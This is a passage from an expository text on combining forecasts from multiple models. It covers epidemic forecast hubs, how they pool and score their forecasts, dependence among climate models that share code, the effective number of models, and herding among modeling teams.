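The two models' 5% points are about 84 and 184, which average 134. Their 95% points are 116 and 216, which average 166. Quantile averaging therefore gives a 90% interval of 134 to 166. In the pool, the lowest 5% of the probability comes entirely from the lower model, because values that small have practically no probability under the other. The lower model has half the weight, so its 10% point, 87, is the pool's 5% point. Similarly, the higher model's 90% point, 213, is the pool's 95% point, so the pool's 90% interval is 87 to 213.

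Both methods have a mean of 150. The variances differ because the pool adds the disagreement between the models to their average variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \mu)^2 = 100 + 2{,}500.$$

The pool's standard deviation is therefore 51. Averaging the quantiles of two normal distributions gives another normal distribution, whose standard deviation is the average of the two, still 10. If the town has 180 beds, the pool gives a 49% chance of running out of beds, and quantile averaging gives about 0.1%.

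Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between the pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the models disagree. If one team assumes that immunity lasts and the other that it fades within months, the truth is probably near 100 or near 200. The pool keeps both possibilities, while quantile averaging puts 95% of its probability between 130 and 170, where neither team expects the outcome. But if both teams are estimating the same growth rate from different noisy samples, one estimate is probably too low and the other too high, and 150 is a better guess than either. Quantile averaging treats disagreement as sampling error that should cancel. That is hard to believe in the invented town, because two teams with accurate standard deviations of 10 would almost never end up 100 apart by chance.

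Howerton and colleagues tried both methods, quantile averaging and pooling, on a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000. They combined four models with different transmission rates. Two assumed lasting immunity, and two assumed that immunity waned after 26 weeks on average, so people could catch the disease twice. The models with lasting immunity couldn't go above 1,000 cases in a year, while those with waning often gave 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging produced a cluster of outcomes in the gap between the two groups, from 1,000 to 1,500, and the pool scored better for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

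Waning immunity hardly affected the height of the peak, because the largest wave came before immunity had faded. For this output, the models differed mainly in their transmission rates, and quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes. When the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging scored better 71% of the time. The best method can therefore differ between two outputs of the same four models.

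The width of the combined distribution matters especially when a decision depends on a threshold. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* describes combined projections for a county with 200 hospital beds. Median peaks were similar under a policy of staying closed and a two-week intervention, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% with the county closed and 34% with the two-week intervention. Single models tended to show less than half of the combined spread, so a planner using only one could easily have missed a risk of that size.

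If every model is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as its probabilities imply, the pool will be too wide unless the models' distributions are identical. The extra width is useful when the models' distributions are too narrow, as those of epidemic models usually are. A single outlier model can also make the pool much wider. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub reduces this effect by dropping the highest and lowest of the teams' cumulative probabilities at each value of $x$ and averaging the rest. Taking the median is the extreme form of this trimming, since it drops everything except the middle. In the simulation, adding an outlier model made the pool of peak projections much wider, and the trimmed pool then beat the untrimmed one for 69% of outcomes.

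### How to score a distribution

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside an interval. For $N$ observations $o_i$ and intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(l_i \le o_i \le u_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A team could reach 95% coverage for its 95% intervals without any skill, by submitting an absurdly wide interval for 19 weeks out of 20 and an impossible one for the last.

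The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a central interval that should miss with probability $\alpha$,

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-o)\,\mathbf{1}(o<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(o-u)\,\mathbf{1}(o>u).$$

Lower scores are better. In the invented town, $\alpha$ is 0.1 for the 90% intervals, so each admission by which the total falls outside the interval adds 20 points. If 150 people are admitted, quantile averaging scores 33, the width of its interval, and the pool scores 126. If 190 are admitted, the pool still scores 126, but quantile averaging misses by almost 24 admissions and scores about 504. A miss of five admissions is enough to cancel the advantage of the narrower interval.

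The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|o-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Hubs usually collect 23 quantiles, which give a median and $K = 11$ intervals. A team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, so it gains nothing from exaggerating or understating its uncertainty.

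The WIS is in units of the outcome, such as deaths, so a large state counts for much more than a small one. Teams also skip some weeks and places, and some weeks are harder to predict than others. Hubs therefore report a relative WIS, which compares models on the targets they have in common. In the forecasting hubs, a value of 1 usually means the same error as a baseline model that carries last week's number forward, and 0.6 means 40% less error.

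### The record one to four weeks ahead

The largest tests are of forecasts, which are simpler to score because they don't depend on an assumed scenario. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub over 79 weeks. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) scored a European hub covering 32 countries. FluSight, the CDC's influenza challenge, switched to forecasting hospital admissions in 2021, and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first two seasons after the change. All the forecasts in the table are for one to four weeks ahead.

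| Hub | Outcome | Models scored | Ensemble's standing | Coverage of its 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19, April 2020 to October 2021 | Deaths | 28, including the ensemble and a baseline | 1st | 90% |
| Europe, March 2021 to March 2022 | Cases and deaths | 29 | Better than 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths | About 95% for deaths; too low for cases beyond one week |
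| FluSight, 2021–22 | Hospital admissions | 21, plus the ensemble and a baseline | 2nd | 86% |
| FluSight, 2022–23 | Hospital admissions | 16, plus the ensemble and a baseline | 5th | 81% |

The ensemble's main advantage is consistency. In the US hub its relative WIS was 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.63 and 0.64 of the two best individual models. But different models led in different phases of the pandemic, so a health official in 2020 couldn't have known which model to follow. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it finished in the top half more than three quarters of the time, which no other model did. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory.

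Individual models varied widely in accuracy. In the US hub, the models' 95% intervals contained the observed value between 31% and 93% of the time. Nine of the 28 entries did no better than the baseline, not counting the baseline itself. In FluSight's 2021–22 season, only five submitted models and the ensemble beat the baseline, so most teams would have scored better by repeating last week's number with suitable uncertainty.

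The ensemble isn't always the most accurate. One FluSight model from Carnegie Mellon University beat it in both seasons. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that the ensemble of 13 teams' forecasts did well but didn't clearly outperform the individual models. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* mentions a comparison of West Nile virus forecasts in which a historical average beat the ensemble and most of the models.

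More recent seasons look better. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, rescored three winters of FluSight ensemble forecasts for the current week and up to three weeks ahead. The ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories covered 81% of observations in 2022–23, 92% in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25. In 2024–25, the baseline had 66% more error than the ensemble. Participation had also grown. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, 38 models had enough forecasts that season for the CDC to evaluate them. The winters differed in timing and shape, so the higher coverage doesn't prove that the models had improved.

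### Why beating the members is a low bar

An average has a built-in advantage over its members. If two models have medians $m_1$ and $m_2$, then for any observation $o$

$$\left|o - \frac{m_1+m_2}{2}\right| \le \frac{|o-m_1| + |o-m_2|}{2}.$$

The same inequality holds for every part of the WIS, so a quantile average with equal weights can't score worse than the average of its members' scores, whatever happens in the epidemic. Medians and trimmed pools don't have this guarantee, but the inequality helps explain why ensembles rank so well. It doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will beat most of its members, and even an ensemble that does has only been compared with other models, which doesn't show whether any of the forecasts were close to what happened.

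How much averaging helps depends on whether the models miss in the same direction. If two models have medians of 100 and 200 and the outcome is 150, their errors cancel. If the outcome is 300, the models miss by 200 and 100, and the average of their medians misses by 150, which is no better than their average error.

Epidemic models tend to err together when the trend changes. Suppose cases have been rising by 30% a week and then start falling by 20% a week. After four weeks, a forecast that continued the old trend will be seven times too high. If ten teams estimated weekly growth at between 20% and 40%, their forecasts will all be far too high too, and so will any average of them, since an average can't be lower than the lowest forecast.

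Cramer and colleagues found that, in four waves of COVID-19, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some places, such as North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of the observations. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide, and the central forecasts still lagged behind both the rise and the fall in deaths.

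A sharper failure came in FluSight's 2022–23 season, when influenza admissions rose early and fast, reaching 26,600 a week nationally by early December. In the worst week for forecasts one week ahead, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the observed number in only 29% of states and territories. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest weekly figure was 15%. Coverage averaged 81% over the season, but the weeks with the lowest coverage were among those when hospitals most needed the forecasts.

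European forecasters also had trouble with turning points. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the rebound caused by the Alpha variant in March 2021 was hard to predict, even though restrictions were fairly stable at the time. In England, *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports that the combined projections fitted the data better than the individual models did, but their scores were worst around peaks and troughs.

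Deaths are easier to forecast than cases, because most people who will die in the next two weeks have already been infected, and many appear in the case counts. Sherratt and colleagues point out that one COVID-19 infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead depends on transmission that hasn't happened yet. The European ensemble's relative WIS for cases worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks, but for deaths only from 0.69 to 0.76. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that in September 2021 the US hub stopped publishing its ensemble's case forecasts beyond one week and its hospitalization forecasts beyond 14 days because they were unreliable.

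Judging models only on turning points would be a mistake, though, because a model that predicted a sharp reversal every week would look accurate in the weeks when one came. Cramer and colleagues warn that choosing such weeks afterward rewards models that do this. A forecast of a surge can also help make itself wrong if people read it and stay at home.

### Trained weights against equal weights

An obvious improvement is to give more weight to models that have done well. Frutos and colleagues tested this for influenza with the formula

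$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}},$$

where $r_m$ is the relative WIS of model $m$ over the previous two, four or six weeks. When $\theta$ is zero, all models have equal weight. With $\theta = 2$ and two models scoring 0.8 and 1.2, the better one gets 69% of the weight, and with $\theta = 10$ it gets 98%. Each week the researchers chose the value of $\theta$ that would have worked best over the recent weeks, and they limited any one model to 30%.

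Researchers compared six trained ensembles, three medians and three means, with the equally weighted median that FluSight uses. In every season, both nationally and for the states, at least one trained ensemble did better, but it wasn't the same one each time. For national admissions, the median with six weeks of training had 3% less error than the equally weighted median in 2022–23 and 9% less in 2023–24, but 8% more in 2024–25. The trained means had 2.3 to 3.6 times as much error as the equally weighted median for national admissions in 2022–23.

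With six candidates, it isn't surprising that one wins in hindsight. The strongest evidence for training comes from the state forecasts, where both versions with two weeks of training beat equal weights in all three seasons, by 2 to 13%. That may be a real improvement, but the median version had 10% more error than equal weights for national admissions in the first season. Training also requires several weeks of scores at the start of each winter, because the set of models changes from year to year. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the equally weighted median for now.

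The COVID-19 results were also mixed. In the US hub, trained ensembles worked well for deaths, where the same models tended to stay accurate, and less well for cases, where the best models changed from week to week. A model's score over the last few weeks is partly luck, so weights that follow it closely may favor models that suited the previous phase of the epidemic.

In Europe, whether the hub used a mean or a median mattered much more than how it weighted the models. It began with a mean but switched to a median in July 2021, because a few highly anomalous forecasts had made the mean ensemble's intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later compared the options over the whole period, and the figures below show their errors relative to the baseline.

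| Target | Equal-weight mean | Trained mean | Equal-weight median | Trained median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For forecasts of deaths one week ahead, weighting models by their past performance improved the mean by reducing the influence of bad models. Taking the median instead improved accuracy slightly more and required no record of past performance.

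### Projections months ahead

The Scenario Modeling Hub had a harder task, because its projections ran for 12 to 52 weeks. Howerton and colleagues evaluated both the scenarios and the models' performance under them in 14 public rounds from 2021 and 2022, each with four to nine models.

The organizers usually meant the two settings of each uncertain factor to bracket the true value. Of the 28 factors, 19 could be checked against later data, and the true value fell between the two settings for 14 of those 19. Unanticipated variants were a bigger problem. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before one of these variants became dominant. The hub also published its projections an average of five weeks after defining the scenarios, so some of the assumptions were already old.

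The 22-week figure depends partly on how the evaluators defined a valid scenario. After Omicron, the hub routinely included a vaguely defined hypothetical variant that could escape immunity. The evaluators had no data to check the assumed degree of escape, so they counted these rounds as valid throughout.

In weeks when the scenario was still plausible, the ensemble, a trimmed linear opinion pool, usually did better than the individual models. Across 42 comparisons, one for each combination of round and outcome (cases, hospitalizations or deaths), it came first in 19, first or second in 29, and in the top three in 39, or 93%. Each round had only four to nine models, so an entry picked at random would have finished in the top three 30 to 60% of the time. The ensemble's 93% is a good result, but less remarkable than it would be in a field of 40.

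The ensemble's 95% intervals covered 79% of observations for cases, 80% for hospitalizations and 78% for deaths, about twice the coverage of the median individual model. Pooling therefore corrected much of the teams' overconfidence, as the theory predicts, but observations still fell outside the intervals about four times as often as they should have. A hospital that prepared for the top of the range would have had more patients than it planned for more often than a 95% interval implies.

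Compared with a naive model that kept the current numbers constant, the ensemble averaged 46% less error for cases, 39% less for hospitalizations and 58% less for deaths. But the results varied widely between rounds. In its best round for cases, the ensemble had 86% less error than the naive model, and in its worst it had more than three times as much.

Howerton and colleagues also compared the Scenario Hub's projections with the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts. The projections had 41% more error for hospitalizations, 48% more for cases and about twice as much for deaths. The forecasters had more recent data, but the evaluators chose the most realistic scenario afterward, which helped the projections.

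The ensemble was poor at anticipating changes of direction. The evaluators labeled each observed and projected week as increasing, flat or decreasing relative to two weeks earlier. The ensemble's median had the right label 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In weeks when the observed numbers were increasing, the median was increasing 24% of the time and decreasing 23% of the time. The four-week forecasts, which used more recent data, were also right only 43% of the time overall.

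The hub's accuracy varied greatly between waves. It did worst on the Delta wave, although later estimates of how easily Delta spread fell within the range it had assumed. Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, protection from vaccines faded unexpectedly fast, and people changed their behavior during a quiet early summer. The projections still gave officials a useful warning of a resurgence, although the projected timing and size were wrong.

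The hub did much better on the first Omicron wave. Early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios, people's behavior was relatively stable, and the variant infected so many people with earlier immunity that differences in immunity mattered less. In the two rounds covering this wave, the projections for cases and hospitalizations were even more accurate than the four-week forecasts. The next round, on waning immunity, went badly. The protocol had fixed the average duration of protection and its minimum level, but some models were very sensitive to exactly how protection declined to that minimum. In the last three rounds, the ensemble correctly projected new waves and their approximate size, but was less accurate about their timing.

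### Scoring a projection whose scenario did not happen

A projection can miss because the scenario was wrong, because the model was wrong, or both. If $x_s$ is the set of conditions in the scenario, $x_o$ the conditions that actually occurred, $f$ the model and $o$ the observed outcome, then

$$o - f(x_s) = \big[o - f(x_o)\big] + \big[f(x_o) - f(x_s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the model's error under the real conditions, and the second is the effect of the wrong assumptions. The two can offset each other. Suppose a scenario assumes that 70% of people get vaccinated, and a model projects 10,000 admissions. In fact 78% get vaccinated and 9,500 people are admitted, so the projection is only about 5% too high. But when the same model is run with 78%, it gives 7,000 admissions, which is 2,500 too low. The wrong vaccination figure raised the original projection enough to conceal most of that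 error.

Howerton and colleagues couldn't calculate $f(x_o)$ because the teams had run only the four scenarios, so they tried to keep the second bracket small. They dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant had passed 50% of national infections. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the data on vaccination and variants, or gave two scenarios equal weight when they couldn't tell which of the two was closer. They then calculated coverage and the WIS as for an ordinary forecast.

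This only partly solves the problem. If the models had been well calibrated and the scenarios correctly chosen, the selected scenarios should have had the best scores, but they did in only 24 of the 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a less realistic scenario or the discarded weeks scored better, so the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The evaluators also matched scenarios to national data, although vaccination and behavior differed between states.

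A better test would be to rerun the old models with the conditions that actually occurred, as Howerton and colleagues suggest. The teams would have to use the code and parameters from the original projection, so that they couldn't adjust the model to a known outcome.

Even a perfect rerun would test a model only under the conditions that occurred. There are no observations of a winter in which the variant never arrived. Early rounds also made assumptions about how closely people followed distancing rules, and the evaluators found no data detailed enough to check them. The lack of observations also makes it hard to test how the models are combined, so the choice between the pool and quantile averaging for scenarios has to rest partly on an argument about what disagreement among the models means.

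Officials often care most about the difference between two scenarios, which is even harder to check. Round 14, for example, compared an extended booster campaign with a restricted one, but the country had only one campaign that fall, so half of the comparison has no observed outcome. A model could match the hospitalizations that followed and still be wrong about how many the boosters prevented, if its errors about immunity and behavior offset each other. It could also get the difference right while badly missing the total. Trials and comparisons between vaccinated and unvaccinated people can test the assumed protection, but the projected benefit also depends on prevented infections, which can't be counted directly.

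## Shared code and the effective number of models

Averaging epidemic models does little good when they all miss the same turning point, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models. Climate scientists have particular reason to worry about shared errors, since many of their models contain the same code.

### Why more models may not help

Suppose $N$ models estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average, $\bar e$, then has variance

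$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big] = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The last term comes from the models' separate errors and shrinks as $N$ grows. The term $\rho\sigma^2$ comes from the error they have in common, and adding models doesn't reduce it. With independent models the variance would be $\sigma^2/N$, so the correlated models are worth only

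$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty models with $\rho = 0.3$ count as $20/6.7$, or about three. However many more models join, the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here.

| Models | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

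Correlated errors also make the average look more accurate than it is. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1°C and the correlation $\rho$ between models' errors is 0.3, the average of twenty models has an error with a standard deviation of 0.58°C. An analyst who assumes independence will estimate that error from the spread between the models, which reflects only their separate errors and has a standard deviation of about 0.84°C. Dividing by $\sqrt{20}$ gives 0.19°C, about a third of the correct figure, because the calculation omits the error the models share.

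### Family trees

A modeling center usually builds a new model from its previous one, and a new group may start from another center's code. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature or rainfall. Judged by this output alone, models were strongly similar if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model.

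Knutti and colleagues (2013) found in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* that most CMIP5 models were closely tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. Part of any agreement between successive generations of CMIP therefore comes from code that both contain.

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced model code through the published literature. They covered 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and sorted them into 12 main families. They concentrated on atmospheric physics because, as Stanley (2023) explains in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, researchers think it contributes most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, especially through the treatment of clouds. The three largest families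 made up about 70% of CMIP6, compared with 52% of CMIP5.

Models in the same family often had similar climate properties, but some families were much more uniform than others. In a 2024 summary of the study, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that the six CMIP6 models descended from the atmosphere model of Britain's Hadley Centre had very similar feedbacks and, as a family, above-average climate sensitivity. The two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, spread widely around the overall average. Models that share a component can still behave differently because each team tunes the parameters to suit the rest of its model, much as the wheat groups calibrated one crop model in several ways. A family of 17 models may therefore contain a good deal more information than a single model.

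### Counting the effective models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, calculated an effective number for 24 models from the third phase of CMIP. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, such as temperature, rainfall and wind, by comparing its output with observations from 1979 to 1999. Many of the maps looked alike, and the average correlation between two models' maps ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

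To find similarities beyond the biases common to all the models, they first removed from each map the part that matched the average error. They then counted the effective models in two ways. The first method uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of correlations between the models' maps:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the 24 maps are unrelated, the eigenvalues are all equal and the formula gives 24. If the maps are identical, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the formula gives 1.

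The second method compares places instead of models. Pennell and Reichler listed the 24 models' errors at one place and again at a distant place, correlated the two lists, and repeated this for many pairs of places. Chance alone produces larger correlations, positive or negative, when there are fewer independent models. After a standard transformation, the variance of these correlations is $1/(n-3)$ for $n$ independent models, so a variance of 1/6 implies nine.

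The eigenvalue method gave about 7.5 effective models and the other method about nine. Both figures are averages, and estimates for individual quantities ranged from about three to 15. Twelve models contained about 75% of the information in all 24. The researchers estimated that a 25th would add 1 to 1.5%, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

Duplicated code explained surprisingly little of the gap between the actual and effective number of models. When Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that had a close relative in the ensemble, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Teams also use similar resolutions, numerical methods and approximations for small-scale processes. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, a review of the problem, adds that teams read the same literature and evaluate their models against the same data. They may also bring their results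 closer to each other's without exchanging any code.

Even 7.5 is too high for judging the accuracy of an average, because the calculation leaves out the error common to all the models, which averaging can't cancel. With that error included, the eigenvalue method gave three to four. The result also depends on how the effective number is defined. When every pair of models has correlation $\rho$, the eigenvalue formula becomes $N/(1+(N-1)\rho^2)$. For 24 models with $\rho = 0.3$ it gives 7.8, although their average is only as accurate as that of three independent models. All these figures describe errors in the present climate, and Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that a model's skill at simulating average conditions may have little to do with its skill at simulating trends.

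The multi-model average generally matches observations better than any single model, and some researchers take this as a sign that the models are diverse and their errors offset. Rougier, a statistician at the University of Bristol, offers an explanation that doesn't require offsetting biases. In a hypothetical case, Model A is 3°C too warm in one region and 1°C too warm in another, while Model B is 1°C too warm in the first and 3°C too warm in the second. Their average is 2°C too warm in both regions. Its mean squared error is 4, compared with 5 for each model, so the average is more accurate than either model even though every error is in the same direction.

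### One vote per family, weights and subsets

Models that share code can shift an average as well as make it look too certain. Suppose three related models put climate sensitivity at 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4°C, and two unrelated models put it at 3.0 and 3.4°C. The average is 4.4°C if all five models count equally, and 3.9°C if the three related models are first averaged and counted as one.

In *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*, Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to CMIP. They measured the distance between models by comparing maps of average temperature and air pressure from 1905 to 2005. To make related models easier to recognize, they left out regions where all the models look alike or where repeated runs of one model differ a lot. They grouped models into a family if the models were closer to each other than to any model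 outside the group and the typical distance between them was below a threshold.

The 37 named CMIP6 models fell into 19 groups, counting each model without relatives as its own group. The 29 CMIP5 models fell into 20, so CMIP6 had no more independent groups than CMIP5, despite having more named models and almost three times as many simulations.

The researchers then drew one model at random from each family and repeated the draw 10,000 times. On average, the median climate sensitivity in CMIP6 fell from 3.87 to 3.44°C. In CMIP5 it fell by only 0.11°C, because that ensemble's families were smaller and didn't tend to have high values. Sampling one model per family removed more than 60% of the difference between the CMIP5 and CMIP6 medians. Kuma and colleagues instead weighted models by family, which lowered the average sensitivity in CMIP6 by about 0.25°C. They got very similar results when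 they divided the weight at each branch of the family tree, so that two recent offshoots of one model each count for less than a model that branched off earlier.

Grouping models into families takes judgment. Merrifield and colleagues call their threshold subjective and say they set it so that most of CMIP6 wouldn't merge into one large family. Grouping models by output can also give different families than grouping them by shared code. Two Japanese models, MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L, share an atmospheric component, but their output differs more than that of most unrelated pairs. Models from two French centers formed a family although their similarity couldn't be traced to a common atmosphere.

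Analysts who don't want to sort models into families can use continuous weights, for example

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/a^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/b^2}},$$

where $D_i$ is the distance of model $i$ from observations and $S_{ij}$ its distance from model $j$. The constants $a$ and $b$ determine how quickly distance matters. The numerator rewards performance, and the denominator divides the weight among near copies. Three identical models with no other relatives have a denominator of 3, so together they count as one.

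Some users can afford to work with only a few models, for instance when they need to run a detailed regional simulation for each. Merrifield and colleagues' method selects the subset that minimizes

$$C = (1-\alpha-\beta)P - \alpha I - \beta S,$$

where $P$ is the subset's distance from observations, $I$ its independence and $S$ the spread of its projected changes. The user chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In one application to European summers, Merrifield and colleagues could form 65,780 different sets of five models from 26 in CMIP5. Thirty-five of these sets were optimal for some choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The method eliminated nearly all the candidates, but the user's priorities still determined which of the 35 sets to use.

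### The models that warmed too fast

Giving each model family one vote left the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity in CMIP6 at about 5.4°C, because at least two unrelated models had values above 5°C. Assessors needed evidence from outside the ensemble to decide whether such values were plausible.

Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C and that 27% were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. A review of historical observations, ancient climates and physical processes had pointed to less warming, with a 90% range for sensitivity of 2.2 to 4.9°C. The very sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing it.

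Earlier IPCC reports had mostly weighted every model equally. Critics had long objected that the models weren't independent, but the spread of the models was consistent with the other evidence, and nobody had found a better method that worked in general. With CMIP6, the spread no longer matched that evidence. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that weighted the models by their agreement with observed warming. It combined this average with results from a simple climate model set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, the assessed warming in 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C below the plain average of the models, or 15 to 29% less warming when measured from 2015–2020.

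This solved the problem only for a few global quantities. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, warned that researchers studying regional effects or daily extremes still had only the full set of models, and that many reports of climate change being "worse than we thought" came from the hot models. As a shortcut, they suggested keeping only models with a transient climate response (the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year) between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This nearly reproduces the IPCC's global figures but discards 40% of the models. A similar screen on climate sensitivity discards 60%.

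Those models may contain useful information about other things, such as future drought in the North American southwest, which is very uncertain but largely unrelated to climate sensitivity. Researchers can keep every model by comparing them all at the same level of warming, as Lehner and colleagues did for precipitation. They then need a separate estimate of when the world will reach that level, and the speed of warming may also affect the result.

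Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*, opposed downweighting the hot models in impact studies. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) also defends these simulations, for exploring what would happen if sensitivity were very high. Hausfather and colleagues agree that the simulations are useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. The review's 90% range leaves roughly a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 4.9°C. The remaining dispute is about how much the hot models should influence estimates of likely effects.

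Giving each model an equal vote is crude, but it prevents an analyst from adjusting the weights to favor a preferred answer. Someone who weights models has to choose the observations, the measure of distance and the penalty for a poor match, and those choices may not improve the projections. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no subset of models that predicted significantly better than the full ensemble. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that in a study of Australian rainfall, choosing models for their performance on one variable made estimates of other variables worse and uncertainty ranges too narrow. Optimizing for several variables separately and merging the selections gave better results. An analyst who excludes the hot models also can't present the narrower range of warming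 as a finding of the ensemble, because the exclusion produced it.

### When shared code is correct

The $\rho$ in the effective-number formula is the correlation between models' errors, which neither a family tree nor a comparison of outputs measures. Two models that use the same correct equation for how carbon dioxide absorbs heat will give similar results without sharing any error from that equation. If many teams adopt a scheme because it works, giving their whole family the weight of one model reduces the scheme's influence without good reason.

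Early versions of ClimWIP, a method that weights models by performance and independence, used the same variables for both purposes. As models came closer to reality, the method could have counted their justified agreement as dependence. Its developers then used separate variables. To identify related models, they chose the absolute levels of temperature and air pressure, which modelers have not traditionally prioritized when tuning. Similar values are therefore more likely to indicate a common origin, but they don't show whether the inherited code is right. Merrifield and colleagues likewise say that limiting a family of models to one vote is not a judgment of the models' quality.

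Pennell and Reichler's method is less open to this objection because it starts from how far the models' results differ from observations. But it can't test how the models will respond to carbon dioxide levels that nobody has yet observed. The case for discounting agreement within a family of models is therefore strongest for processes such as cloud feedbacks, where observations constrain the models poorly. It is much weaker for how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which physicists can measure in a laboratory.

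## Herding among modeling teams

Models with no code in common can still converge, because the people who build them read each other's papers, meet at workshops and then change their models. These changes are often justified, as when a team learns at a meeting that its demand data are out of date. Teams may also converge because they all adjust their models to fit the same historical record, or because nobody wants to be the outlier.

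Herding means that teams move their results toward each other's for reasons other than new evidence about the world. The published numbers rarely show whether this has happened. Suppose five teams estimate the cost of a policy at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and after a workshop they all report between 38 and 42. If they exchanged good data, the true cost is probably near 40. If the outer teams moved only because they were afraid to stand out, the spread has narrowed but the average is no more accurate than before.

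### Why a team might hide its own result

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations can have good reason to copy other managers and ignore their own information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, restate the model with two managers, A and B, who decide one after the other whether to invest. Each has a private signal, good or bad, about whether the investment will pay. Smart managers get informative signals and dumb ones get noise, but no manager knows which kind he or she is. Employers see the decisions and the outcome, then revise their opinions of both managers.

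1. A has only her own signal to go on, so she follows it.
2. B sees A's decision and can work out her signal. Suppose A invested and B's signal is bad. The two signals cancel, and B thinks the investment is as likely to fail as to succeed.
3. Smart managers tend to get the same signal, because they are looking at the same truth, while the noise that dumb managers get is unrelated. If A and B disagree, the market suspects that at least one of them is dumb.
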